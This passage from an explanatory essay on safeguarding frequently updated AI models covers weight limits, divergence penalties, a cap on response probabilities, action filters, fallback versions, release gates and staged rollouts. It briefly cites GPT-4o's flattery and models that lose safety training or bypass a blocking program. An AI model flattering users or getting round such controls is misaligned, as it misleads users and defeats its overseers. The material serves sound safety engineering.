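The compromise is to allow learning within set limits and keep a tested version as a fallback. NASA's rocket controller has such limits, and in its early design it could at most halve or double its steering commands. For a single gain, the compromise is probably the best of the three policies, because engineers can check the whole permitted range before launch and the controller can still respond to some surprises. The main objection is that nobody knows how to define a comparable range for the weights of a language model.

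### Setting limits for a neural network

The most literal equivalent would be a limit on how far each weight can move. This works badly, as a small example with invented figures shows. Suppose the output of one unit determines whether a network refuses a request. The unit multiplies each of 10,000 inputs, all +1 or −1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. The network refuses if the total is positive. The total is typically about +1 or −1.

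If every weight changes by 0.0002, which is 2 per cent of its size, and the changes are random, the total moves by only about 0.02. If the changes all push the total the same way, it moves by 2, enough to turn a clear refusal into a clear acceptance. Training does push weights in consistent directions, so the developer cannot rely on the changes cancelling out. To prevent this reversal, the developer would have to limit each weight's change to less than 1 per cent, and closer decisions would need a tighter limit. A limit that strict might also prevent the model from learning anything useful.

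Developers can instead limit how far the new model's responses depart from those of the tested model. Training often includes a penalty on the average of ln(q/p) over the new model's responses, where p is the probability of a response under the tested model and q is its probability under the new one. But a small average still allows a large change in the probability of a rare response. With an average of 0.1, the probability of a harmful response could rise from one in a million to about 1.2 per cent.

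A strict cap would prevent this. The new model drafts a response, to which the old model assigns probability p and the new model assigns probability q. The system keeps the draft with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. If it discards the draft, the old model answers instead. A given response can therefore reach the user as a kept draft or from the old model, each with probability at most p. However much the weights have changed, no response can become more than twice as likely as before, so the one-in-a-million response stays at or below two in a million.

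The cap limits improvements in the same way. If the old model gives the correct response to a question 1 per cent of the time, the capped system cannot give it more than 2 per cent of the time. That improvement is of little use, whereas doubling a rocket's gain can be enough to save it. The protection also weakens over a series of actions. If the system applies the cap separately to each of ten steps, a particular harmful sequence could become 1,024 times as likely.

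Limiting what the system is allowed to do is more practical. A fixed program can block payments above a certain amount, or commands to a particular computer, whatever the model has learned. This gives a guarantee if the model cannot change or bypass the program, but only for actions that a simple rule can describe. Such a rule would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, which was all ordinary text.

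A fallback is easier to provide because developers can store the old weights. But restoring them does not undo advice people have followed or messages the system has sent. The stored version may also be out of date by the time anyone needs it, so developers would have to keep testing it under current conditions.

### Testing each update

Because suitable limits are hard to define, developers such as Cursor and OpenAI rely heavily on gates, which are tests that an update must pass before release. The FDA's change control plans also work as gates, with the validation method agreed in advance.

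A gate needs many tests to detect rare faults. If a fault does not appear in n independent tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a harmful behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 requests therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, and each update needs a new set of tests.

Frequent releases give even a good gate many chances to fail. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 releases a year. If 2 per cent contained a serious fault and the gate caught 95 per cent of those, almost two faulty releases would still reach users every year. Reusing the same tests also weakens the gate, because developers gradually select versions that happen to do well on them.

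Restricting what an update can change makes gating easier. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a form of distillation that does this. It largely prevented the loss of safety in Llama, but it also preserved Mistral's already unsafe behaviour. Their models went through only three rounds of training, so the results are weak evidence about a model that receives hundreds of updates.

A developer can also release an update to a few users first. With a million requests a day, a fault in one request in 1,000 causes 1,000 failures a day after a full release, but only ten if the new version handles 1 per cent of requests. The developer would probably stop the release after ten broken tool calls, but might well miss ten flattering answers among 10,000.
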